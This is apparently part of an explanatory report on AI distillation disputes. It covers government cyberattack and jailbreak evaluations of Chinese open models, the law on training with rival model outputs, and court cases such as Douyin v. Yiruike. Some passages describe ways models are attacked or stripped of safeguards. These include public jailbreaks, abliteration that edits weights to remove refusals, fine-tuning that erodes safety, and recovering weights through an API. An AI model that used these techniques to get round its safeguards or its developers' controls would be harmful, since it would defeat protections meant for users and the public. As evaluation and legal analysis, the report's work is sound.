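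K2 Thinking was closer to the American models in ability. It solved 50.5% of the tasks on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5 and 42.2% for gpt-oss. It scored 93.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8% and Opus 4's 82.2%.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) combined nine benchmarks into one score. It borrowed a method from school testing, which estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the chance that the model solves the task is

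$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The odds for GPT-5.5 are therefore higher than V4 Pro's by a factor of

$$10^{(1260-800)/400} \approx 14$$

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public.

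K3 did better than earlier open models but much worse than the best American ones. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The institutes also ran a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

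| Test | GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | not given | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the two best |

One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the attacker started with access to it. Even so, the 2024 judgement about cyberattacks is out of date, because an open model can sometimes complete such an attack alone. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that a separate UK AISI analysis found the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models had narrowed this year.

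The comparison with American models measures K3's ability better than its marginal risk, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American companies' external safeguards for these tests, which ordinary criminals can't do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A better starting point for estimating the risk K3 added is what attackers already had, namely GLM-5.2 and the public versions of closed models. The institutes' figures show a clear improvement over GLM-5.2 but do not show how many more attacks would succeed in practice.

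CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests support a narrower conclusion about particular models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, succeeded. A buyer would therefore be wrong to reject GLM-5.2 because of DeepSeek's hijacking results.

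### Why these scores do not reveal a model's origin

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain K3's weak results on exploits. A student model may learn common programming patterns from its teacher without learning the hardest skills, but a laboratory with fewer chips or less training data about security could get the same results without distillation.

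A test score is evidence of distillation only if distilled models are more likely than others to get it. Nobody has measured how often either group trails by this much, but suppose that 80% of distilled models and 70% of other models do. An investigator who started at 50% should then raise the probability of distillation only to 53%.

Comparing a suspected student's scores with the teacher's doesn't help much either. K2 Thinking beat Opus 4 at mathematics but scored lower at software engineering, with 56.2% against Opus 4's 66.7%. Treating lower scores as evidence of distillation and higher scores as evidence against it would therefore give contradictory results for the same model. A student can also overtake its teacher through later reinforcement learning.

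The eight-month lag also has more than one possible explanation. A laboratory that trained on the answers of each new American model would always be some months behind, but a laboratory with less computing power might be too. The United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security.

Weak safeguards are equally poor evidence of a model's origin. DeepSeek's compliance rate could be 94% because training on another model's answers weakened its safeguards, or because the company put little effort into safety training.

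### Do distilled models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic connects the theft and security arguments. It said in February that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the models they learned from, and that publishing them spreads dangerous abilities beyond any government's control. It cited no test of the first claim. The full argument has four steps:

1. A laboratory trained its model on an American model's answers.
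2. The answers gave the new model dangerous abilities that it would otherwise have lacked.
3. The new model did not learn its teacher's safeguards, and the laboratory did not add good enough ones of its own.
4. Publishing the weights allowed people to do harm that they could not have done before.

Only the first step is an allegation about what a named party did. Nobody has publicly measured the second step for any of the accused laboratories.

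The third step depends on the kind of safeguard. Some safeguards are separate programs on the provider's servers that screen prompts and answers. A student model cannot learn these from the answers, and a thief who copied only the weights would not get them. Other safeguards are part of the model, which the developer trained to refuse certain requests. A student model can learn to refuse if its training examples include refusals, but a laboratory that wants Claude's programming skills has little reason to send requests that Claude would refuse, such as requests for malware. If the laboratory keeps only answers that solve the problem, it will also discard any refusals it receives.

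Experiments have given mixed results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues found that models wrote less toxic text after being trained on ChatGPT's answers. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got the opposite result in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They took a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a set of mostly harmless questions with answers written by an OpenAI model. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

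In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues also found that Llama became less safe after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's reasoning. R1 itself had weak safeguards, so this result is poor evidence about what a model trained on Claude's outputs would learn.

These results are consistent if the effect of training on another model's answers depends on the model being trained. Such training can teach some restraint to a model that has none, and can weaken restraint that a developer has already added. None of the three studies tested a large model trained on Claude's answers to programming questions. The third step is plausible, but no one has directly shown it for the models in dispute.

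A laboratory that distils another company's model can also add its own safety training afterwards. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling Claude, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI gave it, even with a public jailbreak. It refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-writing tasks that had no openly malicious purpose, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.2 itself learned from Claude, but its safeguards suggest that an accused laboratory's model need not have "many protections stripped out entirely", as Anthropic's post puts it.

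Refusals give an open model limited protection because users who run the weights themselves can remove them by further training or by abliteration, which means editing the weights to suppress the internal pattern that leads the model to refuse. This applies to American and Chinese open-weight models alike. A developer can instead try to remove the dangerous ability itself. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot said in October 2026 that before publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. Maier noted that outsiders could not yet check the company's numbers, because Moonshot AI had promised the weights only by November 4 in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The change also did not affect the original K3 weights, which were already public.

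The fourth step does not depend on distillation. A laboratory that trained a dangerous model entirely on its own data and published it without safeguards would create the same risk. But distillation could bring a dangerous ability to open models sooner, and if it did so by six months, defenders would have six months less to prepare. That is a good reason to connect the two issues, but its strength depends on the second step, which has the least evidence.

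### Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Developers of open models can also accuse others of wrongdoing. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, announced a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A user soon noticed that the model's name in Cursor's software contained "kimi-k2p5". A Moonshot employee said that Composer 2's tokenizer matched Kimi's.

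Moonshot had published K2.5's weights under a licence that allows commercial use but requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. Cursor was reportedly earning about $2 billion a year, or roughly $167 million a month, and did not display the name.

Cursor then confirmed that it had started from K2.5, and said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into that base. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention Kimi a mistake. Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor and said Cursor was using K2.5 through the hosting firm Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. That greatly weakens the case for a breach, because an owner can agree to different terms with a particular customer. Without such an agreement, leaving out the name would probably have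 broken the licence.

The dispute over K2.5, an open model, was about what one company had done with Moonshot's work and whether Moonshot had allowed it, not whether open models are safe. It also reversed the usual roles, with an American company using a Chinese laboratory's model.

### Why open weights help investigators

K2.5's weights were public but Composer 2's were not, so outsiders could not run the kind of weight comparison that linked Pangu Pro MoE to Qwen.

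Security testers benefit from published weights too. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own cloud servers, so neither developer could see the test questions or change the model during the test. Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights when CAISI and UK AISI tested it, and the institutes ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted.

The public cases of copied weights are a biased sample. Outsiders could examine Llama3-V and Pangu Pro MoE because their developers had published the files. A company that copies an open model and sells access only through an API is much harder to catch, so the lack of similar findings about closed models is weak evidence that their developers copy less often.

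## Is it unlawful to train on another company's model outputs?

No US statute specifically forbids training a model on another model's answers. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) argues that whether a developer has broken the law depends mostly on how it gained access to the other model and which contracts or statutes limited that access. Specialists disagree about the rest. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret litigator, told The New York Times in June 2026 that it was not clear whether distillation is illegal (Beck Reed Riden, *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*).

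A model's owner can sue for breach of contract, theft of trade secrets, copyright infringement or unauthorised access to a computer. Breach of contract is usually the easiest to prove, though the owner may recover little money. The computer-access claim is much stronger if the distiller kept using the model after the owner had banned it.

### Breach of contract

OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use forbid customers from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms forbid customers from using its services "to train competing AI models". In most US states, a model's owner suing for breach of such terms must prove that a valid contract existed, that it met its own obligations, that the other party broke a term, and that this caused a loss.

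When Alder's rival Birch had an employee open 60 accounts and save 90,000 answers, the employee presumably clicked to accept Alder's terms. US courts generally enforce terms accepted that way, and giving a false name doesn't free anyone from them. Alder would also have to show that the employee was acting for Birch. Then it would need evidence of what Birch did with the answers, because using them to compare two models may not count as developing a model.

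Consent is harder to prove when the developer used a reseller. The reseller opened the accounts and accepted the terms, and the developer may never have seen them. The model's owner could argue that the reseller was the developer's agent, or that the developer knowingly induced the reseller to break its contract, a separate wrong called tortious interference. Messages between the developer and the reseller would be the best evidence for either argument. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, brought a tortious interference claim against the start-up Ross Intelligence. It alleged that Ross had obtained its material through a contractor after being refused a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. A developer that bought old transcripts from a data vendor is even further removed and may have had no contract with the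 model's owner.

Even a clear breach may lead to only small damages. If each of Birch's 90,000 answers was 2,000 tokens long and cost $15 per million tokens, Birch paid Alder $2,700 for them. Alder received its full price, so its loss has to come from customers who later left. Suppose it lost $10 million in sales after Birch released its new model, but would have lost $9 million of that even if Birch had never used the answers. Its damages would be $1 million. To prove that figure, Alder would have to show how much the answers improved Birch's model, which is the hardest thing to prove in any distillation accusation.

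A company can avoid some of this difficulty by setting the damages in advance. In late 2024 the social network X changed its terms to charge $15,000 for every million posts that someone views beyond a daily limit. Courts enforce such clauses only if the sum was a reasonable estimate of the likely loss rather than a penalty.

The owner may also struggle to collect on a judgment against a Chinese company. China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments, although Chinese courts have enforced some American ones. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce because both countries have joined the New York Convention, which requires courts to enforce them with few exceptions. A company with American assets or customers, such as Alibaba, has more to lose from a US judgment than a laboratory that operates only in China.

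### Does copyright law override the contract?

Federal copyright law overrides, or pre-empts, state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright. This can defeat contract claims, because contract law is state law. In X Corp. v. Bright Data, Judge William Alsup relied on pre-emption when he dismissed X's claims in May 2024. Bright Data had scraped public posts from X and sold them, although X's terms banned scraping. Users owned the posts and X had only a licence to use them, so Alsup reasoned that X was trying to create a "private copyright system" over other people's work. He later let X pursue amended claims that the scraping had impaired its servers.

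A distiller could similarly argue that if nobody holds copyright in a chatbot's answers, federal law leaves everyone free to copy them, and a company should not be able to take that freedom away through its terms.

The model owner's best argument that copyright law does not pre-empt its contract claim comes from ProCD v. Zeidenberg, a 1996 case about a CD of telephone listings that copyright did not protect. The buyer put the listings online in breach of the licence. A federal appeals court enforced the licence because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who accept it. But in 2022 a different appeals court held that copyright law pre-empted a contract claim by the lyrics site Genius, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions. The outcome may therefore depend on which court hears the case.

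An owner could reduce the risk of pre-emption by suing over the false accounts and the breach of regional restrictions, since the terms that prohibit these control access, not copying. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic alleging both kinds of breach. A claim limited to these breaches would probably be worth much less, however, because most of the financial loss comes from the competing model.

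### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a secret sue in federal court. The owner has to prove three things:

1. The information is valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means.
2. The owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. The defendant acquired it through what it knew or should have known were improper means, or disclosed or used it without consent in circumstances the Act covers.

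Model weights can easily meet the first two requirements if the developer guards them. A model's answers are different because the company sells them to anyone with an account. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that a trade-secret claim against ordinary distillation is therefore very unlikely to succeed.

The Act also says that reverse engineering is not an improper means. Someone who buys a competitor's machine may take it apart to learn how it works, and the Supreme Court treated this as fair in Kewanee Oil v. Bicron (1974). The law permits reverse engineering partly because doing so keeps trade secret protection weaker than patent protection. An inventor who wants protection against people who work the invention out for themselves has to apply for a patent, publish the details and accept that the protection will expire. A distiller can argue that asking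 a model questions and studying its answers is also reverse engineering.

The owner can respond that opening thousands of accounts in false names is misrepresentation, which counts as "improper means." legallayer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* similarly notes that trade-secret law shifts the dispute from what a developer built to how it obtained its material. But lying to obtain information does not make the information secret, just as stealing a published novel is a crime but not theft of a trade secret.

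The best precedent for an owner is Compulife v. Newman. Compulife sold access to a database of life-insurance prices and offered individual quotes free on its website. A competitor hired a hacker whose bot requested more than 43 million of them. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that taking quotes could support a misappropriation claim even though each one was free. The court reasoned that Compulife had allowed people to look up as many quotes as they could, but "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". After a retrial, the same court upheld a finding of misappropriation in 2024.

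Distillation is similar in that a single answer from Claude is no secret, but 16 million of them might reveal something that no ordinary customer could learn. The comparison is weaker because Compulife's secret was a database of prices, and the bot collected enough quotes to give the competitor a large part of it, whereas 16 million answers would not give a competitor Claude's weights. A student model learns to behave like its teacher in some respects, so the owner would have to persuade a court that the behaviour itself is the secret, even though every customer sees some of it. Sokhansanj also points out that Compulife's case included allegations of copied software code, which distillation cases do not.

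An owner would have a better claim over information that it hides even from paying customers, such as a model's weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used an API to recover some of the weights of two small OpenAI models, the whole final layer of each, for less than $20. They did this by sending requests chosen to exploit access to token probabilities. Hidden reasoning traces could also support such a claim, since providers take steps to conceal them and a rival could profit from having them.

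Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence that distillers had obtained complete non-public reasoning. Google says it protected its reasoning traces from the February campaign, and the reasoning that distillers allegedly got Claude to write out may differ from its hidden trace. To use this trade secret theory, an owner would need logs showing that hidden material left its servers. Sokhansanj notes that one recent lawsuit claimed a competitor took trade secrets by jailbreaking a model, but it settled before a court could rule on that claim.

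Just Security calls the status of systematically extracted outputs a "novel question", and Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* also treats the law as unsettled. If an owner did win, a court could order the defendant to stop using the secret and award the owner its losses and the defendant's gains. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court could add as much as twice that amount. The law can also apply to conduct abroad if an act that furthered the theft took place in the United States. In 2024 an appeals court applied this rule to overseas sales by Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had taken secrets from Motorola.

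### Who owns a machine-written answer?

To win a copyright case, the plaintiff must prove that it owns the copyright in an original work and that the defendant copied protected parts of that work. The defendant can still win by showing that the copying was fair use.

Ownership is the main obstacle to a copyright claim over model outputs. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) explains that US copyright protects original human expression, a rule that a federal appeals court confirmed in Thaler v. Perlmutter. Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture with his computer system as its only author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026. According to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that a prompt alone does not generally make its writer the author of the output, and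 it rejected calls to change the law to counter foreign distillation.

A model's owner could argue that it holds copyright in the model's answers because its employees chose the training data and decided how the model should write. But shaping answers in general is very different from writing a particular sentence. The argument is even harder for OpenAI and Anthropic, because their terms assign whatever rights they have in the answers to their customers. A distiller who broke those terms might lose the benefit of the assignment, but the answers would still have to be protected by copyright for the provider to have an infringement claim.

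Some of the text a model outputs has a human author. This may include the standing instructions a company writes for its chatbot, or a customer's own story that the model has edited. Copying such text could infringe copyright, but it is a tiny part of what a distiller wants. Copyright also does not cover methods or abilities, so it does not stop a rival from building a model that solves equations the same way Claude does. In Sega v. Accolade (1992) and Sony v. Connectix (2000), courts even allowed companies to copy a competitor's protected code temporarily, because the companies needed to study how it worked.

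### What Thomson Reuters v. Ross decided

Thomson Reuters v. Ross is the closest a US appeals court has come to the issue of training a competing AI system, although the case concerns the work of human editors rather than a model's outputs. The editors write headnotes on Westlaw that summarise the points of law in court opinions. Ross wanted to build a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from those opinions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant".

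The contractor turned thousands of headnotes into questions. The "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so the search engine learned from the editors' judgement as well as their wording. The evidence of copying was unusually strong because the court had the training memos. An expert for Ross identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared these headnotes with the original opinions and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of them had been copied.

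Fair use depends on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. In February 2025 Bibas ruled against Ross. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), he found likely harm to the market for legal research and to a potential market for AI training data. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose while aspiring to compete directly with Westlaw.

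The ruling matters for the fair-use part of a distillation case because a laboratory that trains a chatbot on a rival chatbot's answers is building a direct competitor. It probably has a weaker defence than a company that uses the same answers to study language. But the court reached fair use only after deciding that Thomson Reuters owned copyright in its headnotes, which people wrote. Claude generated the answers that Moonshot allegedly collected, so an AI company hoping to stop distillation can use Ross to argue against fair use, but would still face the harder question of whether anyone owns copyright in the answers.

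The ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* may hurt the same company as a defendant. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) takes this view for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The ruling does not settle this, because Ross's system only returned existing passages and the court noted that it was not generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. A one-sentence statement of a legal rule is a plausible example.

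Ross asked all the court's judges to reconsider, arguing that the panel had "asked the wrong question" at every step (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the judges refused on December 2 and that Ross plans to go to the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court takes few of the cases brought to it.

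### Do weights contain copies?

Two European courts gave different answers in November 2025 on whether a model's weights can count as a copy of its training material. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that any had happened in Britain. It argued instead that the finished model was an illegal copy brought into the country. The High Court disagreed, finding that the weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. It later gave Getty permission to appeal.

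A week after that judgment, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT produce the lyrics of nine well-known songs almost word for word. The court concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics, and that storing them in its weights was a form of copying even though no one could identify which weights held a particular line. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling.

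The courts ruled differently partly because the evidence differed. GEMA could show that the model reproduced the lyrics, while the London court found that Stable Diffusion did not store the pictures. The courts may still disagree about a model that has memorised a work but needs an elaborate prompt to repeat it.

The Munich reasoning would matter for distillation if a student model had memorised long passages of its teacher's text. An investigator could look for them by prompting the student with the start of one of the teacher's answers. Even a perfect match would help the teacher's owner only if somebody held copyright in the passage. Neither court decided whether a developer owns copyright in its model's weights, a separate issue that matters more when someone copies the weights file.

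### Unauthorised access to a computer

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally get information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding one's authorized access. The computer's owner can also sue under it, usually by proving at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The cost of investigating an intrusion can count towards that sum, but profits the owner loses to a rival model probably cannot.

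For years, companies argued that breaking a website's terms made a visitor's access unauthorised. The Supreme Court largely ended that argument in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. The court held that he had not exceeded his access, because the law covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits, and the database was open to him despite his bad motive. It described the test as whether the gates are up or down.

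A customer who pays for Claude under his own name and then trains a model on the answers looks a lot like Van Buren, who misused information he had permission to get. Sokhansanj concludes that an ordinary breach of terms generally does not create liability.

The case changes if Alder closes Birch's 60 accounts and writes to Birch withdrawing permission, and Birch then opens 40 more in invented names. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), a federal appeals court found a violation where a company kept using Facebook after receiving such a letter and switched network addresses to get past a block. Sokhansanj also cites United States v. Cuomo, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who entered other people's credentials to get protected records from a public website.

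False accounts opened before any ban are harder to classify. The model's owner can argue that it agreed to admit only the fictional person on the form, and that its sign-up checks were a barrier to access. The distiller can answer that the company admitted anyone with an email address and a payment card, so the lie broke a rule but did not get past a real barrier. In Van Buren, the Supreme Court left open whether limits on access must be technical or can also be set by a contract or policy. Anthropic's ban on customers in China could therefore become an important test, especially where a proxy service got around a technical block as well as a written rule.

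To prove unauthorised computer access after a ban, the owner needs a dated record of the ban, proof that it reached the accused, and evidence that the same organisation controlled the new accounts. The owner doesn't need to prove that anyone trained a model, so its own logs may be almost enough. Unauthorised access is therefore the claim under US statute that best fits what companies can show. Just Security also calls it a more direct fit than trade-secret law for criminal charges, but says indictments of people in China would be hard to enforce.

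### Europe, Britain and China

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive generally allows people to observe, study and test a publicly available product. If the product isn't public but they possess it lawfully, a valid contract can forbid this. An API could fit either description, since anyone can subscribe but only on the provider's terms. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026) treats distillation in Europe as a problem of trade secrets, contract and healthy competition.

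EU law is more favorable to the contract claim than Alsup's ruling was. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held, in Ryanair v. PR Aviation, that the EU's database rules don't prevent the owner of an unprotected database from restricting its use by contract. A European court might therefore enforce a contractual ban on training on a model's outputs even if nobody owned those outputs. The EU's separate database right is a less promising basis for a claim, because it protects investment in collecting existing material, not in creating it.

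British trade-secret law largely follows the directive, but British copyright law differs in a way that could help model owners. A 1988 statute gives copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation, which could be the customer who wrote the prompt or the company that built the model. The work must also be original, a requirement that is hard to apply when there is no human author. The government has consulted on abolishing the computer-generated works rule.

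China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law took effect in October 2025. It bars businesses from using fraud, or evading technical controls, to improperly obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms that business and disrupts competition. Its wording fits the accusations against Chinese laboratories better than any of the American claims do. The accuser would not need to prove that the model's answers were secret or had an author. But Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so it might struggle to show harm to competition there. It would also need a Chinese court to accept its logs as proof. Chinese courts have also applied competition law in a dispute over copied model parameters.

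Chinese copyright law also protects AI-generated work somewhat more readily than American law does. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected an AI-generated picture because the user had made creative choices in the prompts and settings. It gave the rights to the user, not the model's developer, so the decision would be of little use to a company like OpenAI.

### Can laboratories that trained on other people's work complain?

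Many people find the accusations hypocritical because American laboratories trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's text, often without asking. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies. Lichtenberg reported that when Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories five months later, a Reddit user responded with "How the turn tables", a joke from the television comedy The Office.

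Elon Musk accused Anthropic of stealing training data on a massive scale. He later testified in his case against OpenAI that his own company, xAI, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, according to Mondaq. He added that AI companies generally distil one another's models. If that is true, the Chinese laboratories differ from American ones more in how much they distilled and how they hid it than in the practice itself.

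Just Security responds that the Chinese laboratories allegedly used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions, which is different from reading public web pages. It adds that authors can sue American companies in American courts, and have done so. It also argues that the US government has its own interest in keeping advanced AI capabilities away from China's military, whatever the companies did.

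The difference in conduct is the best of these answers, but it is less clear-cut than it sounds. Reddit has sued Anthropic, alleging that Anthropic kept scraping its site after saying it had stopped. Anthropic disputes this. The distillers also generally paid for the outputs they collected, while American companies took much of their training text for free. The national-security argument may justify government action, but it does not make the companies' own complaint fairer.

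A claimant's past misconduct would probably not defeat its lawsuit. A US court can refuse an injunction to a claimant with "unclean hands", but only if the misconduct relates closely to the matter in dispute, and copying novels has little to do with whether Moonshot opened false accounts.

The objection has more force against the legal theories that a company chooses. Laboratories defend their training as fair use, partly by arguing that a model learns patterns from books without replacing them. Judge Alsup accepted much of this argument in June 2025, when he ruled that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. A laboratory that relies on this reasoning can't easily say that training on its own model's answers is wrong in itself, though it can argue that a rival chatbot competes with it more directly than Claude competes with a novel. Pre-emption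 raises a similar problem, because a laboratory sued for scraping would want copyright law to override the website's ban, yet it would want its own ban on training to survive when it sues someone else.

A laboratory can avoid the contradiction by complaining only about fraud and evasion and accepting that the same rules apply to its own data collection. Sokhansanj makes a related argument about new legislation. He says frontier laboratories have learned from published research, open-source software and their users' data, and that giving them broad rights to stop others from learning from their models would concentrate power in a few companies. That is a good argument against creating property rights in model outputs, but it doesn't justify using false accounts to collect them.

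### The claims compared

The table assumes that the accused collected answers and did not take the weights file. The first four rows describe US law.

| Legal route | Hardest element | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Proving a loss, and proving consent if the accused used a reseller | Damages, sometimes an injunction |
| Trade secrets | Showing that answers sold to customers contained a secret | An injunction, and damages of up to three times the proven amount |
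| Copyright | Finding a human author whose rights the company owns | An injunction and damages |
| Computer access | Showing that the accused got past a barrier and did not merely break the terms | Compensation for the cost of the intrusion, an injunction or prosecution |
| Chinese competition law | Showing harm to the company and to competition in China | An order to stop, and damages |

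## What have courts decided about copied models?

In March 2025, a Beijing appeal court found that the operator of a camera app had unlawfully used a competitor's model, which is the clearest ruling on copied model weights. American judges have so far dealt with source code and hidden instructions, and their main rulings concern what an accuser must allege before a case can proceed. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a developer may train a large language model on a rival's answers.

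### Douyin v. Yiruike

Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, offers an effect that turns photos and live video of people into comic-style characters. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*, the company trained the model behind it on real-life images and matching characters that artists had drawn by hand, and kept adjusting the model's structure and weights. Yiruike, a Beijing company, later added a similar effect to its app B612. Douyin sued for damages and an injunction, alleging that the two models were highly similar internally.

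The court compared the models themselves and found them nearly identical in structure and in the data of their convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across an image to pick out edges and textures. Separately trained networks can share a structure, but they do not normally end up with matching weights. Similar pictures would have been weak evidence, because comic effects tend to look alike.

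Douyin may not have needed a court order to get Yiruike's model. Effects that work on live video usually run on the phone itself, so each app probably contained a copy of its model that an engineer could extract.

Yiruike then had to explain the match. A company that had trained its own model could have shown the court its training pictures, early checkpoints and training logs. Yiruike submitted no evidence of substantial differences, and the court concluded that it had directly used Douyin's model. China IP Law Update reports no estimate of how often unrelated models would match this closely. Such an estimate would matter more if someone had retrained or disguised the copy.

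The court decided the case under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause that requires businesses to act in good faith and follow business ethics. It reasoned as follows:

1. Douyin had invested heavily in developing the model.
2. The model gave Douyin an innovative advantage, income and other market benefits, which together amounted to an interest that the law protects.
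3. Yiruike used the model's structure and parameters without permission.
4. This broke the accepted ethics of the AI business, harmed Douyin, disrupted competition and damaged consumers' long-term interests.

The court held that a model's structure and parameters "constitute competitive interests", as quoted in China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025). It did not find copyright infringement, according to the OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026). Copyright is a poor fit for weights because it protects human expression, and a training program sets the weights. A trade-secret claim would also have been difficult if Douyin had put the model on millions of phones. Under Article 2, the court did not have to decide whether the weights had an author or were secret. But "business ethics" is a vague standard, so developers get less warning of what the law forbids.

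The appeal court upheld the lower court's decision against Yiruike. China IP Law Update does not report the damages, so its account does not show how much a Chinese court thinks a copied model is worth.

Unlike American courts, Chinese courts do not have to follow earlier judgments, but the Supreme People's Court publishes "typical cases" to encourage consistent decisions. Its September 2025 list included a case on AI model weights, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*. Other Chinese courts are therefore likely to treat direct copying of weights as the court in that case did.

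Courts might not treat distillation the same way. Suppose Yiruike had run 100,000 selfies through Douyin's effect and trained its own network on the results. The effects might have looked as similar, but the convolutional layers would not have matched, and Yiruike would not have used Douyin's parameters. A court could still find that Yiruike had exploited Douyin's investment. Mondaq's *The Evolving China's Judicial Practice in Anti-Unfair Competition* describes a ruling against a company whose software scraped product data from a shopping platform. The court protected the data because the platform had spent a lot on lawfully collecting and processing it. An AI company could make a similar argument about its model's answers, though it would have to explain why customers who had paid for those answers could not use them as they liked.

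The ruling is also of little help to the owner of an openly licensed model such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, because it depended on Yiruike having no permission to use Douyin's model.

### xAI v. Li

Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, on August 28, 2025. Li had been one of its first 20 or so engineers and had helped train its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on July 25, the same day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI.

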